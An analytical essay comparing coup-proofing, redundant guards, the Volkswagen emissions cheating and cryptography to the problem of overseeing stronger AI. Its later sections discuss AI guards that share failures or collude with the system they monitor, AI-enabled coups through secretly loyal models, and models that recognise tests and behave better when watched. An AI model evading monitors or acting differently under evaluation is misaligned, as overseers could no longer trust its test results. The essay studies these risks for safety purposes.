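Most research assumes that a dangerous enemy makes a coup more likely, because the government has to build up its army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reach a different conclusion with a simple model. A general who seizes power must first beat the ruler's own defenders and then face the enemy that the army was supposed to fight. Let *Q* be the chance that the coup succeeds, *W* the chance that the general's army defeats the enemy, and *c* the cost of attempting a coup. Let *b* be the value of the general's present position, on a scale where death or prison is 0 and ruling the country is 1. A loyal general can expect *W* × *b* and a disloyal one *W* × *Q* − *c*, so a coup is worth attempting when

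*W* × (*Q* − *b*) > *c*.

In the model, a force of size *m* beats an equally well-led force of size *r* with probability *m* / (*m* + *r*). Suppose the army has size 3, the ruler's own defenders have size 1, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. A coup would succeed 75% of the time. If the enemy also has size 1, the left side of the inequality is 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.26, and the general rebels. If the enemy has size 12, the left side falls to 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07, and the general stays loyal, because even if his coup succeeded, he would probably then lose the country to the enemy.

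In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the enemy can always keep the army loyal by rewarding the general and limiting his troops, though the army may then be too weak to fight well. The ruler is in danger when the general knows more than she does. If she pays for an army of size 3 because she expects the larger enemy, she will lose her office if the general has learned that the enemy is small. If she wrongly expects a small enemy, her army will be loyal but likely to lose the war. People who relied on an AI to tell them how dangerous a rival country's AI was would have the same problem, since the answer would affect how much power they gave their own AI.

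The model treats the army as one person. Real coups need many officers to act together, and most methods governments use against coups are meant to prevent that.

### Ways to divide an army

The most common method is counterbalancing, which means building armed forces to rival the regular army, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that such a force must report to the government separately from the military chain of command. A guard that took orders from the army's chief of staff could not protect the government from him. The force also needs access to the places that plotters would try to capture.

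Governments also divide command by giving several intelligence agencies overlapping duties and separate lines to the leader. These agencies can watch the army and one another, so an officer who tries to recruit a colleague for a coup risks exposure. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) also stresses civilian control of the ministries that command armed men. When a lieutenant tried to seize power in Gabon in 2019, forces that normally answered to the interior minister were crucial in stopping him. Rulers appoint commanders who would lose from a change of regime, as Saddam Hussein did by drawing heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority.

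A smaller army budget leaves plotters with fewer resources but gives soldiers a grievance, while a larger one may satisfy soldiers but also make a coup easier. Rival forces set up to check the army need secure funding of their own. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* lists adequate money for parallel armies and security agencies among the policies that protected the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Costa Rica chose the cheapest option and abolished its army, which few countries with hostile neighbours would risk.

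Some armies hardly need these measures because their officers think seizing power would be wrong. De Bruin says the American military has absorbed that norm. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that making soldiers more professional would make them obedient, but other scholars answered that a professional army without outside constraints could still remove a government it thought incompetent. In *Right or Wrong*, a look back at thirty years of American experience, Feaver (2025) gives norms more weight. He considers the most demanding norm to be that civilians have the right to be wrong, which requires officers to obey even when they disagree.

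### What rival forces achieve

Many earlier studies of counterbalancing looked mainly at rulers who used it and stayed in power. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2021) describes how she included cases where it failed. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record the security forces of 110 countries. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents the resulting dataset, which runs from 1960 to 2010.

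Erica De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces outside the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that she also traced what happened in 16 attempts, 12 of which failed. Rival forces can hinder a coup because their commanders rarely meet the army's, which makes it hard to agree on a plan. In the 16 attempts, however, it mattered more that members of the rival force had their own motive to resist, since the new rulers would probably have disbanded or demoted it.

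But rival forces did not discourage soldiers from attempting coups. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a government created a new force. De Bruin thinks the new force provokes the army, which resents losing money and status to it. She acknowledges that the data fit another explanation equally well, that rulers create new forces because they already have reason to expect a coup.

The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their rulers stayed in power. Mali's ruler lost power after creating a militia, but Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard, lost power too.

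A ruler's yearly risk of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Using the world averages of 4% and 50%, the risk is 2%. If a new force cut the chance of success to 30% but raised the chance of an attempt to 7%, the risk would be 2.1%, slightly higher than before. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a force that makes coups less likely to succeed can still leave a ruler no safer. An attempt that meets armed resistance is also more likely to grow into a civil war, as one did in the Dominican Republic in 1965, two years after a bloodless coup there.

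Other research is mixed. According to Jin, a 2012 study by Powell found that the number of a country's ground combat forces had no effect on coups, but that paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and successes. The coup researcher Gutmann is "unimpressed" by rival forces' ability to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in power, but that their risk of eventually falling to a coup stays high.

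### Niger's presidential guard

Niger's presidential guard was recently central to both a success and a failure in preventing coups. In March 2021, days before the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, took office, the guard stopped soldiers who were trying to reach the palace. Bazoum kept the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, in his post.

On 26 July 2023 Tchiani's presidential guard confined President Bazoum to his palace. The regular army was much larger and could have attacked, but the next day its command endorsed the takeover, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the country's forces. Tchiani said he was saving Niger from a "gradual and inevitable demise" at the hands of jihadist insurgents.

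The guard was close to the president, separate from the army and willing to fight for its position. These traits make a rival force effective, but they also helped Tchiani overthrow Bazoum. De Bruin argues that guards resist coups because they fear what the new rulers will do to them. That reason does not apply when the guard's commander is to be the new ruler. Bazoum had reportedly been planning to replace Tchiani, which would have given Tchiani less reason to stay loyal. The army was a poor check on the guard because it could not rescue Bazoum without a battle around the building where he was held.

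Three years later, Tchiani himself needed protection. Casualties from the insurgency had risen to nearly 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), and attacks had reached the capital, Niamey. Tchiani had meanwhile extended his rule until at least 2030 and promoted officers with personal ties to him. Junior soldiers accounted for many of the deaths and had little say in how the war was fought. In 2025 a garrison at Termit mutinied over shortages and poor conditions, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

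On 29 August 2026 soldiers, some of them from the front in the south-west, took hostages at a barracks in Niamey and opened fire on important sites. A security source cited in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) said mutineers tried to enter the presidential palace, but the presidential guard drove them back. State television went off the air for about an hour. A diplomatic source said the guard then retook the air base "with the help of the Russians". allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports that Russia has confirmed its forces took part.

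The guard was again decisive, but it had foreign help, so it is hard to say whether it would have won alone. To that extent Tchiani, like West Berlin, relied on a stronger ally. The guard's success in 2021 was probably a reason to trust it, but it overthrew the president two years later, so a government can't treat one victory over its soldiers as lasting proof of safety.

### Three guards and one shared flaw

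A ruler who can't rely on one guard can appoint several and hope that they don't all fail together. If each of three guards fails to stop a coup 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all three at once. They might all rely on the same radio network, or all resent the same unpopular president. The chance that every guard fails becomes

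0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times higher than before. More guards hardly help:

| Guards | Chance of a common-cause failure | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1% |

Once a ruler has a few guards, almost all the remaining danger comes from whatever they have in common, so making the guards different helps more than adding another. Testing each guard separately will not reveal a shared flaw, because it looks like an ordinary failure until someone checks whether the others failed at the same time.

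The calculation also assumes that any one guard can stop the coup. If two of the three have to act, the coup succeeds 2.8% of the time even when the guards' failures are unrelated. Letting any one guard stop it is safer but causes more false alarms. If each guard wrongly sounds the alarm on 10% of days without a coup attempt, at least one will do so on 27% of those days.

A guard may be disloyal as well as incompetent. Each new guard adds protection against the others, but also adds another who might seize power, as Tchiani did. If each of three guards independently has a 1% chance of turning on the ruler, the chance that at least one does is about 3%.

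### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers have tested the assumption of unrelated failures more carefully than political scientists could. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to do the same job, and a vote among the programs decides the output. This makes software far more reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

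Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After the programs passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

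Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they often failed together, and on some inputs eight were wrong at once. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The most likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. The shared specification may also have caused some of the shared mistakes, but that would make little practical difference, since programs written to do the same job need a specification of that job. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms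 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

Hardware has the same weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also describe designs that do not rely on a majority being right. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. This protects against every mistake that only one program makes, provided that stopping is safe. That condition doesn't hold for a government in the middle of a war, which can't simply stop using its army.

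### AI systems as one another's guards

Developers could use several AI systems to check one another, much as rulers use rival forces. The arithmetic is the same, and so is the question of how independent the failures are. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

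| Programs | Expected shared failures | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents had lower error rates than the students, but in two of the three languages their programs failed together about 70 times as often as expected, compared with ten times for the students. The totals for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the same awkward inputs made programs fail in all of them. This was one small programming task, so the exact ratios may not hold for others.

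*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a similar pattern more broadly. It measured how often language models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement any two accurate models would show. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models grading other models' answers also tended to favour models similar to themselves. If the trend continues, individual AI systems will become better guards, but combining them will add less protection.

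Random inputs are also an easy test, because a hostile AI would look for the cases in which all its guards fail, much as the Go programs trained to beat KataGo searched for its weaknesses.

Besides sharing mistakes, AI guards might side with the system they are supposed to watch. Presidential guards in De Bruin's cases resisted coups mainly to protect an institution with its own interests. Copies of one AI model would have no such separate interest if they all pursued the same goal. Models from different companies might have more reason to oppose each other, but a hostile system could offer them a share of what it gained. Developers would need to know each model's goals before relying on rivalry between them, and rulers often misjudge the goals of even generals they have known for years.

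The coup record is therefore mixed evidence for the superiority thesis. An unarmed president can stay in charge of thousands of soldiers, which is a case of a weaker party containing a stronger one. But the president does it by setting one armed force against another, and the palace guard must be strong enough to hold out until help arrives. If only an AI of similar ability can guard against a superintelligence, people would be safe only if that AI was loyal. Safeguards that work by different means, such as physical limits on what a system can reach or inspection by people who do not depend on the system's developer, are less likely to share the guarding AI's flaws.

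### Soldiers who can't refuse

Rulers and plotters both depend on soldiers who might disobey. De Bruin told Hamilton College that during the Arab uprisings of 2011, regimes fell where the army abandoned them, while in countries where soldiers repressed the protests, the regime survived or civil war followed. This dependence hinders good governments as well as bad ones, but it has stopped many people from taking or keeping power by force.

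Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader with enough military robots and AI officials would no longer need the consent of thousands of people to seize power. It identifies three dangers. The head of a state or company could openly build AI systems that are personally loyal to them. Someone inside a developer could give its models secret loyalties, which might spread unnoticed to military systems and to the models those systems help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design to itself.

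In all three cases, humans seize power and the AI does what they want. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would make this kind of coup easier, so solving the problem of hostile AI would not prevent such coups. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, the general could count on every soldier, which would raise *Q*, the chance that a coup succeeds.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing, and it would prevent one company's hidden instructions from controlling every weapon. But the coding experiment suggests that systems from five suppliers can still go wrong on the same input, so armies would have to test the systems together to learn how much protection the variety gives. Keeping some human soldiers in positions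 where their refusal could stop an operation would be a different kind of safeguard, although commanders would be tempted to remove it whenever it slowed them down.

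## The university team that exposed Volkswagen's test cheating

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that cleaned their exhaust fully during official laboratory tests but much less thoroughly on the road, much as a disloyal guard can behave well whenever the ruler is watching. Five engineers at West Virginia University measured the difference in 2013, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating two years later. Volkswagen had more resources, including about 10,000 development staff under one supervisor, and knew its own engines better, but its engineers were presumably no more intelligent than the university's.

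### Three cars and a portable analyser

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. By 2012 researchers working for the European Commission had found that diesel cars driven on the road in Europe emitted four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could be much cleaner. The United States had a far stricter limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the ICCT decided to test diesels sold there. The university team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

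The team rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. Each car carried a Horiba OBS-2200, a portable analyser that measures exhaust gases continuously as the car moves. The analyser, gas bottles and other instruments added about 150 kilograms to each Volkswagen. The team drove five routes in California, including a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars then went through the official test at a laboratory run by the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

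The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The laboratory results ruled out the simplest explanations. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test easily, so their emission controls were not broken. The team also ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments, and it gave slightly lower nitrogen oxide readings, so it was not overstating emissions. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit on most roads.

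Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and warned against generalising from a sample of three. They suggested innocent causes for the Passat's results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved urea, the fluid some diesels inject to break down nitrogen oxides.

### How the software recognised a test

In an official test, the car stays in place with its wheels on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. American regulators required road tests for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

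Volkswagen later described the cheating in a statement of facts agreed with the US Justice Department. In 2006 its supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new American limit and still attracted enough customers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published speed schedules. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limit, and the rest of the time it ran in one with much weaker emission controls. In the larger 3.0-litre cars, the weaker controls used less urea, which allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer gaps between services.

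Regulators could not have caught the cheating by repeating the same test. The official tests all followed the same few schedules, so software that could recognise a schedule once would recognise it every time. This is a common-cause failure, as when all of a ruler's guards share the same flaw.

The software could also misclassify ordinary driving as a test. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns while a car is on rollers. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars through a software update in about 2014, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

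### From the first report to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014, and the final report followed in May. When CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking questions, Volkswagen set up a task force to answer them, and its supervisors decided to appear cooperative while concealing the software. In October its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to fix the cars. CARB tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that their emissions on the road were still far too high.

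The regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models, which the company could not legally sell without their certificates. Supervisors at headquarters were briefed on the problem in late July 2015. Hoping to get the certificates, they approved a script on 18 August that continued the deception at the next day's meeting with CARB. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

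Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is about 60,000 times what the university team received for its study.

The measurements gave regulators a reason to investigate, but for more than a year Volkswagen answered every question with another excuse. The threat to withhold approval meant that further delay could cost the company sales. The timing suggests the threat mattered a great deal, but it may not have been enough without the employee who spoke up, since the script shows that supervisors meant to keep lying.

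CARB could refuse to approve new cars, but without a measurement this power did not expose the cheating in the 3.0-litre engines made by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. The university had not tested any cars with these engines. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models that used them until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After Volkswagen's admission in September, the EPA told all carmakers that it was adding tests designed to find such software, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. In November the EPA accused the company of cheating with the 3.0-litre cars too. Volkswagen denied the accusation the same day, but less than three weeks later Audi conceded that it was true.

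Europe had measurements but did not use them to force an admission. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of its European data came from members of a group already planning official road tests for the European Commission. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because European limits were looser and a car without cheating software can still pollute more on the road than in a laboratory.

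### How much of this was luck?

The case is only a partial success as an example of containment, because regulators stopped the harm from continuing but did not prevent it. Volkswagen began the scheme in 2006 and sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States. It had been selling them for about four years before the university tested any, and for more than six before it confessed. Regulators had reason to be suspicious, since the EPA had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in its 1973 models, a case the company settled for $120,000.

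CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, says in a presentation that "serendipity played a major role". The team first planned to test cars near its base in West Virginia and in Florida, but moved the study to California because it could find suitable cars there. The move let it use CARB's laboratory. Without the laboratory results, the road measurements might have looked like evidence of faulty cars or a faulty analyser. The choice of cars mattered too, because if the team had tested three BMWs, it might have told the ICCT that clean diesels were possible, as the ICCT hoped.

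Even the Passat stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on, so a study confined to such roads could have missed the problem. The discovery depended heavily on chance, and it is weak evidence of how often inspectors catch cheats, because nobody can count the schemes that remain hidden.

### Why inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. Its inspectors saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did most of its secret development work in another part of Tuwaitha, where inspectors "had never been before", as their leader Dimitri Perricos later said, in remarks quoted by the Washington Institute.

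In November 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under its supervision, even though Iraq had evaded the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). The inspectors may have accurately described everything they saw. Volkswagen needed software to detect a test, but Iraq could keep its secret work out of the buildings it declared.

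After Iraq lost the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and governments passed them intelligence. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the hunt for large disc-shaped objects seen in reconnaissance photographs. Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the objects had gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles. The objects turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

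Iraq soon admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September inspectors seized documents showing that it was also designing a bomb.

The IAEA has since argued that the stronger powers it gained under a later agreement, the Additional Protocol, would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That is plausible, but Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere, and it was already enriching uranium at another site, Tarmiya. Inspectors got access in 1991 only because a military coalition had defeated Iraq. South Africa's government, by contrast, itself announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, after secretly dismantling all seven devices, according to SIPRI (2023).

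### What a weaker inspector needs

Inspecting a stronger party that wants to cheat depends on two conditions:

1. The inspector has a measurement that the subject cannot distinguish from ordinary use.
2. Someone with the power to impose serious costs is willing to act on the result.

The university team met the first condition without having to understand Volkswagen's software, because it measured the exhaust itself. Better software could not have disguised dirty exhaust. It could only have helped the car recognise the test and behave differently during it. Software that detected 150 kilograms of extra weight, or an unusual pressure in the exhaust pipe, might have fooled the team. A more capable cheat would have more ways to recognise an inspection, as the gap version of the superiority thesis predicts. A mathematical proof does not have this weakness, because its validity does not depend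 on how anyone behaves during the check.

Carder and colleagues suggest that regulators use surprise test schedules or change the schedules periodically. This would defeat software that relies on a published list of speeds, but software could still detect a test on rollers by checking the steering wheel. Measuring cars on ordinary roads is therefore a better safeguard.

### AI models that suspect a test

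The first condition is becoming harder to meet for AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI's testers also find that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

Suspicion does not make a test useless by itself. Let *h* be the chance that a model suspects a test when it is in one, and *f* the chance that it suspects one during ordinary use. Suppose it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing. Its true rate of misbehaviour is then higher than the measured rate by a factor of

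(1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*).

If the model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests but only 10% of ordinary tasks, it misbehaves nine times as often in use as in testing. If it suspects a test 90% of the time in both, it misbehaves equally often in both, and the test result is accurate. Such a model would resemble the Volkswagens that stayed in test mode on the road. Developers therefore need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how well it can tell tests from real work.

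Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The AI company Anthropic has looked for it in its models, using tools that partly reveal what a model is representing as it works. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The choices were not necessarily deceptive. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

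Without that information, a good result is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

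A law like the one suggested in the discussion of West Berlin, which would block a model's release after a failed test, would help with the second condition. But CARB already had that kind of power over Audi, and it approved the cars because it had no way to check Audi's answer.

Developers could build tests from real tasks or, closer to what the university team did, monitor models during ordinary use. Monitoring works best against harm that accumulates slowly. The Volkswagens polluted for years, so researchers had many chances to measure their emissions, and stopping the sales still prevented later pollution. If a model behaved well until it could do something catastrophic, its monitors might have nothing to detect until it was too late.

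## Ciphers and proofs that a weak party can rely on

Some mathematical protections, unlike tests of behaviour, work however the adversary behaves. A cipher can keep a message secret from people who want to read it, and a proof lets someone confirm an answer from a source they don't trust. The stronger party in these cases has more skill at codebreaking or mathematics, or more computing power. For the one-time pad and interactive proofs, mathematicians have shown that the size of this advantage makes no difference.

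### A cipher that no intelligence can break

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver each hold a copy of the same key, a string of random letters at least as long as the message. They number the alphabet from 0 to 25. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. The receiver subtracts the key to recover the message. With the key QDMH, for example, the message STAY becomes IWMF.

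An eavesdropper who intercepts IWMF can try every possible key and learn nothing. The key DLIB would turn the same four letters into FLEE, and every other four-letter message has exactly one key that produces it. All the keys were equally likely, so the intercepted text gives no reason to prefer one message to another. If *M* is the message and *C* the intercepted text, then

P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*).

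The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. The proof holds however intelligent the eavesdropper is and however much computing power they have. The gap version of the superiority thesis is therefore false for this defence.

Shannon's proof rules out recovering the message from the ciphertext alone, but a superintelligence could still steal the pad or bribe the clerk who guards it. The cipher also doesn't hide when a message was sent or how long it was, and it doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who correctly guesses that IWMF means STAY can replace it with VOQL, which the receiver will decrypt as FLEE.

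Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A pad must therefore be at least as long as all the messages it will protect combined, and someone has to deliver it safely in advance. Most people find this impractical, and even governments have not always met these requirements.

### Venona and Enigma

Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads in the Second World War. In early 1942, with the German army close to Moscow, the organisation that made the pads printed about 35,000 pages twice and sent the copies to different users. Adding the same key *K* to two messages is a serious mistake, because an analyst can subtract one intercepted text from the other:

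(*M*₁ + *K*) − (*M*₂ + *K*) = *M*₁ − *M*₂.

The key cancels out, leaving only the difference between two meaningful messages. The analyst can guess a common phrase in one and check whether the corresponding part of the other makes sense.

American codebreakers began work on these messages in 1943, in a project later named Venona that lasted until 1980. The work was slow because Soviet clerks had turned words into numbers with a codebook before applying the pad, and the Americans had to reconstruct the codebook too. They read all or part of fewer than 3,000 messages out of several hundred thousand, but these helped to expose Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb. Their success depended almost entirely on the printers' mistake of duplicating pages. By one count, they read some of 49% of the Soviet security service's cables from 1944 but only 1.5% of those from 1945, when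 few duplicate pages were still in use.

Nobody had proved that Germany's Enigma machine was secure. An operator chose three of five rotors, set their order and starting positions, and connected ten pairs of letters with cables on a plugboard. This gave the army's version about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many to try. But the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the machine's wiring for Polish intelligence in 1932, helped by documents that a German official had sold to France.

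British codebreakers later exploited the fact that Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself. If they expected a message to contain a routine phrase, such as the heading of a weather report, they could rule out every position where a letter of the phrase matched the intercepted text. Machines called bombes then tested the rotor settings and rejected those that led to a contradiction. The bombes did not have to try each of the 150 trillion ways of connecting the plugboard, so they had only about a million rotor settings to search.

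The German navy investigated several suspected leaks during the war and each time concluded that Enigma was safe. Enigma's large number of settings would have justified confidence only if trying them one by one had been the best available attack. Both sides had able mathematicians, but the Allies put far more effort into finding a better attack.

### How long guessing takes

Modern ciphers protect large amounts of data with a short key, so Shannon's proof does not apply to them. An attacker can in principle try every key until one produces readable text. A key of *n* bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2^*n* possible values, so an attacker who makes *r* guesses a second needs 2^*n* / *r* seconds to try them all. The table assumes 10¹⁸ guesses a second.

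| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 10.8 trillion years |
| 256 bits | about 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

An attacker with a million times as much computing power would need 10.8 million years to search all the 128-bit keys. The defender could cancel that advantage by making the key 20 bits longer, which takes almost no extra computation. A large quantum computer would roughly halve the effective length of a key against this kind of search, so a 256-bit key would still be about as strong as a 128-bit key is now. Physical limits also mean that a conventional computer would need more energy than the sun will emit in its lifetime just to count through all the 256-bit keys.

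A weak defender can hold off an enormously stronger attacker if the attacker can only guess. Greater intelligence helps the attacker only if there is a shortcut. Enigma had as many settings as a 67-bit key, but the codebreakers found shortcuts that let them skip nearly all of them.

### Security that rests on unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the ciphers in everyday use. People trust these ciphers because experts have looked for a shortcut and not found one. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains why this trust is better justified for some ciphers than for others.

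A *symmetric* cipher, such as the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. Designers can scramble data in many different ways, and it would be surprising if every one of them had a shortcut for breaking it. *Public-key* encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line, as a browser does when it connects to a bank. It needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo but also has a neat structure, and mathematicians know only a few candidates. RSA, published in 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers someone has multiplied together. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find these primes efficiently.

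Cryptographers have since designed "post-quantum" replacements meant to resist quantum computers, but some failed against ordinary computers. One of them, SIKE, passed the first rounds of review at NIST, the US agency that sets encryption standards. In 2022 researchers broke it in an hour on a standard PC.

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described several worlds we might live in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard. Public-key encryption is possible in "Cryptomania" but not in "Minicrypt", where symmetric ciphers and digital signatures still work. AI Frontiers suggests preparing for Minicrypt by building a system in which trusted companies hand out keys. To limit each company's power, any three of five would have to cooperate to produce a key. People would have more privacy than with no encryption, but they would have to trust those companies, which they don't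 have to do today.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems that Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns puzzles where the task is to decide whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies a list of rules. It implies that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. The practical effect of the disproof is tiny so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method does no better than trying every combination unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. Still, researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis for decades, so long acceptance is limited evidence that a problem is hard.

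### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate for a new post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

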